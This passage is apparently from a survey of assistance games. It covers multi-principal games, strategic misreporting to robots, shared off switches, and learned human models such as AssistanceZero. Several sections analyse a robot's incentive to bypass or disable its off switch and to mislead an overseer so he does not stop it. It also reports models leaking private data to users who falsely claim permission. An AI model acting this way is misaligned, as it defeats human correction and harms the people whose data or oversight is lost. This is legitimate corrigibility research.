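The faulty robot also fails to learn θ from the human's orders. When θ is 1, she orders the safe plan. But the robot thinks that the risky plan is better for both values of θ, so it considers her order equally unlikely under either value and its belief stays at even odds. By contrast, in the game studied by Milli and colleagues, a robot with superfluous features still learns the true weights, provided that the rest of its model is correct.

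Three of the four researchers behind the off-switch paper also worked on *Should Robots be Obedient?*, whose abstract reports that performance degrades when the robot has the wrong features. The error in Carey's robot goes further, because the robot and the human no longer have the same payoff. This removes the basis of the shared-interest property, although the robot avoids the switch and doesn't deceive anyone.

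## Several humans with different goals

In the original assistance game, the human and the robot have the same payoff. A robot that works for two people with different goals can't share a payoff with both. It has to maximize some combination of their payoffs, but each person still wants to maximize her own. Someone who loses out in the compromise may therefore do better by misleading the robot about what she wants.

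*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines a game in which one robot acts for N humans, its principals, who each have a private reward function. The robot maximizes a social welfare function, which combines the N rewards into one number. That number could be the reward of the worst-off person, but the paper's results mostly concern the sum. In the paper's first version of the game, each person does the task herself while the robot watches. The robot then infers what everyone wants and acts for the group. Each person's payoff comes from both her own work and the robot's.

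Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot that does ten hours of housework a week, split between cleaning and cooking. Ana wants it to clean for seven hours, and Ben wants it to clean for four. The robot watches how each of them divides ten hours of their own housework, then copies the average. If both are honest, it cleans for 5.5 hours. If Ana instead cleans for all ten of her hours, the average rises to seven, which is what she wants. If Ben responds by doing no cleaning, the average falls to five, and neither can then gain by changing. The robot still cleans for close to 5.5 hours, but it has learned very little about what Ana and Ben want, because they would have behaved the same way if she had wanted only cleaning and he had wanted only cooking.

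Even with honest principals, someone has to decide how much each person counts. Suppose the principals agree about the probabilities of events, and no other policy would help one of them without hurting another. The economist John Harsanyi proved that the robot's policy then maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that fixed weights are not enough when the principals hold different beliefs, and that the weights should shift towards the person whose beliefs better predicted what the robot observes. For example, if Ana gave rain a probability of 80 per cent, Ben gave it 20 per cent and they started with equal weights, rain would give Ana four times Ben's weight. Both would accept this in advance, since each expects to be right.

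### Gibbard's theorem

A procedure for making a group decision is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a straightforward procedure doesn't use chance, either one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance. These can be straightforward only if they are lotteries over simpler procedures, in each of which either a single person chooses or only two outcomes are possible.

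Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem by treating each demonstration as a ballot and the robot's behaviour as the result of the vote. The theorem then covers every method of learning from demonstrations, provided that people care little about the demonstrations themselves. If the robot can do more than two things, takes everyone's demonstration into account and does not decide by such a lottery, then in some situations someone should adapt her demonstration to what the others do. The theorem does not establish how common those situations are.

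Economists can get around the result by limiting the kinds of preferences people may have, or by charging each person for the effect of her choice on others. Fickinger and colleagues rule out the first method because preferences about real tasks vary too much, and the second because their model has no money. A third hope is that working out a useful lie might take too much computation.

### Computing the best exaggeration

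In December 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) published a second paper with the same main title, which dashed this hope for a common type of learning method. The robot assumes that people plan well but make random errors, and that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as hours spent cleaning. It looks for the single reward function that best explains all the demonstrations together. At the best fit, the robot's expected features match the average features of the demonstrations. A strategic person should therefore try to show

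N × (the features she wants) − (the sum of the features that the others show).

Ana's ideal lie is to clean for 2 × 7 − 4 = 10 hours. In a larger group, the ideal lie may be impossible. If nine other people each show four hours, Ana would need to clean for 10 × 7 − 36 = 34 hours to bring the average to seven. The most she can do is ten, which raises the average from 4.3 to 4.6.

When the ideal lie is impossible, she looks for the closest possible demonstration. She can find it by choosing how often to take each action in each state at each step, rather than by checking every path through the task, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the task's length. This makes the search a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. To set up the problem, she needs to know what the others will show.

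The July paper tested such a solver in a 5-by-6 grid with three features and demonstrations of 40 steps. The strategic person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person cared only about the first feature, she did best by behaving honestly. When the other person cared only about the third, she did better by exaggerating, and the robot inferred a different reward function. The test shows that such a lie is easy to find, but it covered only one grid and two pairs of people, so it doesn't establish how much harm the lie usually does.

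The December paper compares this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They used extreme messages, much as Ana uses extreme cleaning, and sent a great many of them.

### Making lies expensive

Ana's exaggeration has a price, because she spends three more hours cleaning than she would like. Fickinger and colleagues build their remedy on this. They call a game "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own work. Let w be the weight a person puts on her own demonstration compared with the robot's behaviour (the paper writes it β). She then maximizes

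w × (reward from her own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's behaviour).

If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and w is greater than M, a human can't gain by demonstrating dishonestly, however the robot learns. Any demonstration worse than her best one loses her at least 1 unit of reward, which is multiplied by w, while changing what the robot does gains her at most M. She can still choose tactically between options she likes equally.

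For rewards that are not whole numbers, w must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best reward. If the best option is worth 10 and the next is worth 9.9, w has to be over 100.

The paper caps the reward for a single step at M and states its result for tasks of any length, but the argument works only for tasks with one step. Over T steps, the robot's behaviour could be worth as much as T × M to her, so w would have to exceed T × M.

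A voting example shows how much difference a smaller weight can make. Three people choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and chance breaks ties. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. Suppose Ana values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, all three options tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, and she gets 0.4.

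Now suppose she votes by using an option herself, and this counts as much as the group's decision. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the lie is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she stays honest. The share of all possible sets of values that could give someone a reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The July paper gives 1/9 as the share that stops being manipulable, but the correct figure is 2/9.

### When the robot does most of the work

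People usually want a robot to do most of a job. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the weight on the demonstrations, w, falls as the robot acts more often. If each performance of the task counts equally, w is the number of times a person does the task for each time the robot does it. With rewards from 0 to 10, the guarantee holds only if she does more than ten elevenths of the work. Even if every option is worth either 0 or 1, she has to do more than half.

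The guarantee is a sufficient condition, and many people would be honest without it. In the voting example, a lie can pay only if (1 + w) times the value of the second choice is greater than w times the value of the first choice plus 1/3. The share of value sets that meet this condition is 1 / (3(1 + 2w)), which gives:

| How often the robot repeats the group's choice, per demonstration | w | Share that could make lying pay |
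|---|---|---|
| Once in ten demonstrations | 10 | 1.6% |
| Once | 1 | 11.1% |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 27.8% |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 32.7% |
| Demonstrations have no value of their own | 0 | 33.3% |

By the time the robot does ten times as much as the person, most of the protection is gone. In the December paper's grid simulation, the strategic person became honest and the group's total reward rose sharply only when w was above about 100. That threshold can't be compared directly with the bound, because the simulated person used the distance between sets of features as a stand-in for her reward from the robot.

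Other consequences could replace reward from one's own work as a reason to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist message could harm the sender. This would discourage pranks but do little about ordinary exaggeration, which nobody punishes.

The remedy also discourages useful teaching. In the office-supplies game, a person whose own work counted for nearly everything would make only the item she liked slightly better, instead of one of each.

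### Why several humans are harder to serve than one

The July paper also has a bandit version, related to the game in which a robot helps one person who is still learning her tastes. Here, each person already knows what every option is worth to them. In each round, the robot either lets one person choose or chooses for the group. It sees the choices but not the rewards.

With one perfectly rational person, the robot can watch her choose and then copy her for ever, with no regret. With several people, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if everyone is honest. Suppose two people value three options as follows:

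| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The first person always chooses option 1 and the second always chooses option 3. The robot never sees anyone choose option 2, the compromise, so if it commits to one of their favourites it loses 0.2 in every later round. Full rankings would not be enough either, because if both people valued option 2 at only 0.1 and their favourites at 0.9, their rankings would be the same but the compromise would be the worst choice. Some random error in their choices would help, as it does with the tea drinker who sometimes picks coffee.

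Fickinger and colleagues then allow people to choose strategically. The robot counts the option each person chooses most often as her vote, and carries out the winner once. To change her vote, she has to avoid her favourite at least half the time. If her favourite is worth 0.5 and her next choice 0.4, she loses 0.1 each time she avoids her favourite, and the robot's single action can't be worth more than 0.5 to her. Honesty is therefore her best strategy if she has more than ten turns. But if the robot repeats its action 1,000 times, the same argument holds only if she has more than 10,000 turns.

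The robot can learn more than people's favourites by refusing to carry out any choice that a person has made before. People who prefer rewards sooner then work through the options from best to worst. The robot gives each option 1 point for being someone's first choice, 1/2 for being a second choice, 1/3 for a third, and so on. Half the time it picks an option completely at random, and otherwise it picks one with a probability proportional to its points.

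The second lottery is the same as choosing a person at random and then taking her first, second or third choice with fixed probabilities. It is therefore one of the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem allows. With M options, the best possible total is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the total this method achieves on average. This limits the loss in the worst case, but the method can still do badly in particular cases. In the example above, it picks the compromise about 30 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a random choice would.

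### Later work on many principals

Theoretical work on assistance games still mostly assumes a single human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do so in their 2026 paper, as do Lazarski and Fernández Fisac in theirs. Research on people with conflicting goals has moved to language models, which companies commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns a reward function from their choices.

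This training already combines people's preferences, whether or not its designers intend it to. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the standard method ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule. Each answer's score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding several rewordings of one answer can also change the scores of the others.

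*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who lie to influence the result. It shows that one dishonest rater can ruin the outcome of an existing method by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. It also proves, using a relative of Gibbard's theorem, that with k raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case.

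Their own method takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature. Suppose a third person joins Ana and Ben and wants five hours of cleaning. The median of seven, four and five is five, and it stays at five if Ana demands ten, while the average would rise from 5.3 to 6.3. People still have a small incentive to lie because the program only estimates their preferences, but this incentive shrinks with more data. The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently. Unlike the 2020 remedy, it doesn't need people to do any of the work, which makes it more promising for robots that do nearly everything. Nobody seems to have tried it in an assistance game.

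*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the multi-principal assistance game and tests 26 language models that each served several users. In one task, the models had to follow the more senior user when instructions conflicted. Conflict made nearly all of them less accurate. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent, and OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94 to 87 per cent. In another task, some users falsely claimed permission to see private data, and several models leaked more of it as the conversation went on. Yang and colleagues fixed the order of authority in advance, so the experiment tests whether models obey a given rule. It does not address how a model should weigh people's goals or discover what they really want.

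A robot may also affect people it does not work for. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) provides simulated grids for measuring how much an assistant that helps only its user reduces a bystander's ability to influence what happens.

### An off switch that several people share

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the off-switch game with humans who disagree. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the design question but doesn't model it, suggesting that some systems might shut down only if all their overseers agree, while others might let any overseer shut them down alone. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power, gives a similar example in which any of several monitors can trigger a shutdown, so none of them can make sure that one doesn't happen.

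A small extension of the original game shows why the choice matters. Suppose an action is worth 10 to Ana. It is worth −4 to Ben with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. The total is therefore 6 or −20, and for a robot that maximizes the sum, the expected value of acting at once is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4. Ana and Ben are rational and know their own payoffs, and each wants to stop the robot only if the action is bad for them personally.

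| Who can stop the robot | Value of waiting | Deference incentive Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Either of them alone | 0 | −3.4 |
| Only both together | 3.4 | 0 |
| A third person who stops it when the total is negative | 5.4 | 2 |

If either person can stop the robot, Ben always does, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. A robot that counts both people's payoffs sees Ben as an overseer who blocks every good action. If both people must agree to stop the robot, Ana never agrees, so the switch does not prevent the loss of 20. Only the third person gives the robot a positive reason to wait.

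The first two rules have opposite weaknesses, whatever the payoffs. If both people must agree to a shutdown, they stop only actions that are bad for both, so waiting is never worse than acting at once. But it can be worse than switching off, because one person can insist on an action that does more harm than good. If either person can stop the robot, only actions that are good for both go ahead, so waiting is never worse than switching off, but it can be worse than acting. Letting either person stop the robot protects each of them best, but it also gives the robot a reason to disable the switch.

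### Several robots with one human

Research on off switches with more than two players has mostly added robots. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, model two robots that can each either pick one of two actions or ask a human to pick. They call the pair corrigible if the only stable outcome is for both to ask.

When each robot's best action does not depend on what the other does, a more rational human makes the robots more willing to ask. This can reverse when the robots think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best move depends on the other's. A robot with certain beliefs then asks more often as the human becomes less rational.

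The paper also considers a robot that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human who sees the attacker's move. As with a single robot, an uncertain defender has a reason to ask a fully rational human who shares its goal, but gains nothing by asking one who chooses at random. There is still only one human, so the model doesn't include disagreement about what the robots should do.

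Agrawal and colleagues prove that two robots that would each wait for the human alone will also wait together if the values of their actions simply add up. They find that this breaks down in several cases where the values combine in other ways. An earlier version of their paper comes closer to humans with different interests. Two countries each have an AI system that can respond to a cyberattack at once or wait for its own government:

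| | Second system acts | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| First system waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

Both countries do best if both systems wait. But if either system thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will act, it does better by acting too. Each would wait if the other were switched off, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The example assumes the payoffs and does not model how either government uses its switch.

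### Deference, learning and shared interest

No published work on several humans has tested the deference property. The example of Ana and Ben shows that it can fail even when both are rational and fully informed. It holds if whoever controls the switch presses it exactly when the robot's action would lower the total.

The learning property still holds if people's own work matters enough to them, but even then the robot may learn only their favourites. Otherwise, a strategic person can mislead the robot about her true goal.

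The shared-interest property no longer holds when the principals' goals conflict. Ana gains at Ben's expense by misleading the robot. The robot could also gain by misleading Ben. Telling him that a harmful action is harmless might stop him from pressing the switch and so raise the expected total.

Hadfield-Menell and Russell co-authored both 2020 papers. Both papers describe the game with several principals as "no longer fully cooperative", and both end by saying that preventing manipulation is an open problem.

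## Human models learned from data

Most of the robots described so far relied on a formula for human behaviour, such as Boltzmann noise or a fixed planning horizon. Engineers can instead record people and train a neural network to predict what a person will do in a given situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. The network can learn habits that the formulas leave out, but it may predict badly in situations that the recordings don't cover.

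### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence that recordings of human play help an AI work with people. It used a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. This is not an assistance game, because both players know the goal and the AI only has to learn how its partner plays.

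Programs often learn games by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes only help the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They cloned one human model from half of the recordings to train an AI with, and a second from the other half to stand in for a person during tests. AIs trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The AI trained with the first human model came much closer to the best achievable score. In a study with 60 people, it beat the self-trained AIs in three kitchens and roughly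 matched the better of them in the other two.

In one kitchen, the self-play AI had learned to use only one of two pots, and it waited for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other. People partly compensated by learning to work around such habits, which may explain why training with the cloned model helped less with real people than in simulation. The cloned model never adapts to its partner, so an AI trained with it cannot learn to benefit from people who do.

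A planning program that relied on the cloned model did badly. The stand-in behaved differently from the clone, and the program got stuck in loops. It did well only when Carroll and colleagues gave it the exact model of its partner.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added a private preference to the game. A player who dislikes onions may want to make only tomato soup. An AI trained with a varied set of high-scoring partners was not prepared for someone with a different goal, so it added onions to the player's tomatoes and produced worthless soup.

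### A house that only the human can see

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues combined learned human models with a hidden goal in a Minecraft building game that has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each goal is a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The human sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant does not.

At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and a wrong one loses them 1. (The paper prints the reward formula with the opposite sign.) The houses come from a collection that people built in Minecraft, so the assistant can learn what houses usually look like. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training.

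PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding it only for its own actions. They warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could take those actions itself. Even with this change and an extra incentive to place correct blocks, the assistant built only 7 per cent of the house.

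Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising ones. It needs to know what each move leads to and what the result is worth. An assistant knows neither, because both depend on a human whose goal it cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict four things from the history of the game:

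- which actions the search is likely to favour;
- how much reward the players will earn from now on;
- which block belongs in each cell of the finished house;
- what the human will do next.

During the search, the program tries an action for the assistant, draws a human action from its predictions and works out the new state of the grid. It then averages the reward over the possible houses. If it assigns a cell an 80 per cent chance of being glass, placing glass there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the chance is below one half, the placement loses points on average.

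The first tests paired each assistant with a human model made by behaviour cloning:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from better training rather than extra computation during play.

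### Choosing the human model

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to earn as much reward as possible by building alone. Three used behaviour cloning on recordings of five people building 18 houses, half of them with an expert human assistant. The other three used piKL, which starts from a cloned model's predictions and uses search to shift them towards actions that earn more reward.

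The table compares the best predictor of each type with real people. Prediction error is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the moves people actually make when building alone.

| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
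| Cloning with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only model builds far too fast and predicts people badly. The cloned model predicts individual moves best but builds too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this is because its small errors accumulate over a long game. The piKL model predicts moves nearly as well as the cloned model and builds at about the right speed.

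Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best across the full range of human models, while those trained with reward-only models worked worst. The model that best predicted people's moves was therefore not the best one for training an assistant. Milli and Dragan similarly found that better predictions can lead to worse inferences about goals.

The assistant's measured benefit also depends on the human model. The model in the first tests built slowly and left much of the house unfinished, so an assistant could easily raise the completion rate. With the piKL model, AssistanceZero raised completion only from 90.0 to 92.6 per cent, which is about the margin of error. The more dependable benefit is less work for the human, whose building actions fell by 27 per cent, from 245 to 179.

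Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by a method closer to the early stages of training a chatbot. It first learned to predict a human builder's moves without seeing the blueprint, then to imitate the expert assistant. The resulting assistant saved the piKL human only about four actions. This comparison probably overstates AssistanceZero's advantage, since the imitator had only nine games with the expert to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

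### Sixteen real players

In the final experiment, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round alone, each person built it with no assistant, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The order varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and nobody told them which assistant they had.

Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

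This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a helpful assistant for people who did not supply its training data. But the study is small and covers one kind of task, in which the goal stays fixed and the blueprint shows the human exactly what it is.

### What the human model leaves out

Laidlaw and colleagues formally assume that the human's action depends only on the current state and θ. They cite the original CIRL paper, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a weaker result, that in some optimal pair of policies, the robot's action depends only on the state and its belief about θ, and the human's action depends only on those two things and θ itself. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise say that the human's best policy generally depends on what the robot believes.

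A small example shows why the robot's belief matters. Suppose a human is equally likely to want any of four drinks, and has two turns in which to ring a bell or stay silent before the robot pours one. If she can take account of what the robot has already learned, her first signal can narrow the choice to two drinks and her second can identify the right one. But if her choice depends only on θ and the state, and the state records neither the turn nor her first signal, she has to follow the same rule on both turns. The robot can then pour the right drink at most 62.5 per cent of the time, even if her rule allows random choices.

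The assumption therefore rules out a teacher who gives a new hint because the robot missed the last one, or who stops explaining once the robot understands. It still allows her to remove a wrong block, because the block is part of the state. The fitted models are less restricted than the formal definition, because they remember earlier moves and can respond to what the assistant has done. But they can reproduce only the kinds of response found in 18 recorded games, in which the only assistant was a human expert.

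The building game has no action like an off switch. The human cannot stop the assistant, and the assistant cannot ask for permission or disable anything. The assistant can do nothing, but this does not hand the decision to the human. Removing a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it, so an assistant can do well by acting first and accepting corrections later. That would be a poor policy for irreversible actions.

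Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception. The building game is a weak test of this claim because both players can see every block. Emmons and colleagues showed that a robot may gain by hiding something from the human when it has private information.

### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

No learned model will match people exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error in the model can distort the goal a robot infers. They measured model error by how much the model's action probabilities differ from the human's, and goal error by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

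Their negative result covers any task with a continuous range of actions. For any human model and any set of recordings, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the robot's estimate of θ has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot infers whether she prefers low or high numbers. She behaves as the model predicts, with one exception. If she strongly prefers low numbers, she is about a billion times as likely as predicted to pick a number in one tiny interval, say around 0.9. If the interval is much narrower than a billionth, this hardly changes her overall behaviour. But if the robot's only recording is of a choice from that interval, it infers that she prefers high numbers, even though the choice is strong evidence that she prefers low ones.

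Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the recordings so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a limit on the error in θ when the human and the model both satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the value of an option must never make a person less inclined to choose it. The average squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average difference between the real and predicted behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds.

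The condition sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. The limit can also be very loose. For a short-sighted human, they bound the difference in behaviour by

2 · A · R · |g − h| / ((1 − g)(1 − h)),

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and g and h are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the bound is 900. This is far too large to guarantee anything useful.

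Their experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, better human models led to better estimates of the goal. One test used landings by 10 people, who tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues cloned a single policy from these landings and treated it as the true human. As they moved the robot's model step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy, the error in the inferred goal fell. But every model in this test was a mixture of near-perfect play and the cloned policy, so its errors were milder than those a network trained on too few recordings might make. Hong and colleagues also warn that relying on the limit when its condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

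Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they ask whether the inferred reward ranks all possible plans in the same order as the true one. They show that assuming the wrong noise level does not change this ranking. Doubling both a person's noise and their reward leaves their behavior unchanged, so a robot that is wrong about the noise still infers the true reward multiplied by a constant.

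Other errors are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. As described earlier, adding Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)] to a reward does not change behaviour, but these additions cancel only if γ is right. If the robot assumes 0.95 and the truth is 0.96, a state where Φ is 1,000 leaves 10 points uncancelled, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. An error about how actions change the world can have a similar effect.

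Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in behaviour can cause large errors under any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward. For example, someone who barely prefers tea behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee, so a tiny modelling error can reverse the inferred preference. That mistake would do little harm, since the person hardly minds which drink they get, but the paper's measure counts it as a large error because it ignores the strength of preferences.

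They criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between rewards in a way that can make opposite preferences look close together, and for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. But their own results cover the worst case among a very wide range of reward functions, and they acknowledge that a narrower range might avoid some of the problems. The building game has such a range because every θ is a layout of blocks, and no layout can include a huge Φ. This may partly explain why an imperfect human model worked there, but designers of a general assistant could not narrow its range of possible goals that far without risking the exclusion of the true one.

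### Language models that play the human

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would help over many messages, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a conversational assistance game along these lines, though their assistant reasons during the conversation and needs no extra training. It writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then predicts how the user would answer a question, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

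On household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. The users were simulated, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a different user model from the one simulating the users, so it had to work with some error.

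In a question-answering task, the user could also correct an answer or end the conversation. The assistant then often answered at once and relied on the user to correct mistakes. This is sensible for answers, but it depends on the user noticing the mistake and bothering to object. Ending the conversation is the closest equivalent to an off switch, but the assistant cannot prevent it, so the game does not test whether it would have an incentive to.

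Simulated users may be too helpful to stand in for real ones. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), most researchers prompt a language model to play the user, which requires no human data. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) finds that such models are more cooperative and better organized than real users, and can make assistants look better than they are. It instead trains a model to behave like a user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines how simulated users drift back into acting like assistants. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users spoke and responded much more often than the human participants, who mostly worked in silence. An assistant that expects frequent corrections could mistake that silence for approval.

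Some studies involve real people, but not as users. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant and questioned a simulated shopper. They identified the right product in only 48 per cent of sessions, which shows that the task is hard but does not show how a real shopper would behave.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant without inferring the user's goal. The assistant learns to increase the user's ability to bring about changes, and to hand back control when an important decision comes up. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. Handing back control resembles deference, but the assistant had no off switch to bypass, because users could reject any suggestion.

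### When the model underrates the human

The off-switch example (+10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20) shows what a learned model could do to deference. Acting at once is worth 7, and waiting for a human who is right with probability q is worth 11q − 2. Suppose that she is right 95 per cent of the time, but the robot's learned model says 75 per cent:

| | Human's accuracy | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
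|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's calculation | 75% | 6.25 | 7 |
| Truth | 95% | 8.45 | 7 |

The robot bypasses the human and loses 1.45 on average. It shares her goal and has the right belief about the action, so the only error is in its model of her. Skalse and Abate's reassuring result about noise levels does not help here, because the payoffs are fixed and the robot cannot rescale them to make up for the error.

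An error of this size could come from too little data. If the robot sees only four of her decisions, there is a 17 per cent chance that it sees exactly one mistake and estimates her accuracy at 75 per cent. With 20 decisions, the chance of an estimate that low is about 0.3 per cent. But more data would not correct a systematic error, such as one caused by recording people who were still learning the controls. The cloned model in the building game similarly underestimated people's ability, completing 71 per cent of the house in the time that real players completed 95 per cent.

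The error may also persist, because once the robot stops waiting for the human, it no longer sees what she would have decided and gets no evidence that she is more reliable than it believes. The opposite error does less damage in this example. If she is right 75 per cent of the time and the robot believes the figure is 95, it waits and loses 0.75, but she keeps control of the switch.

### Measured help and untested deference

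AssistanceZero did well when Laidlaw and colleagues measured helpfulness, but nobody has tested the deference property with a human model learned from data. The example above shows that the property can fail when the model underrates the human's accuracy. The property holds if the robot's estimate of her accuracy stays above the threshold set by its belief, which is 82 per cent in the example.

The learning property has better support. In the building game, the assistant learned from real people's actions and corrections even though its human model was imperfect. Hong and colleagues give a condition under which small errors in the human model cause only limited errors in the inferred goal, but without such a condition the property can fail.

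The shared-interest property holds as long as engineers train the assistant on the shared reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions breaks this property. In their impact statement, they cite Russell's argument that assistance games could help solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, but their experiment had no off switch, so it provides no direct evidence for that argument.
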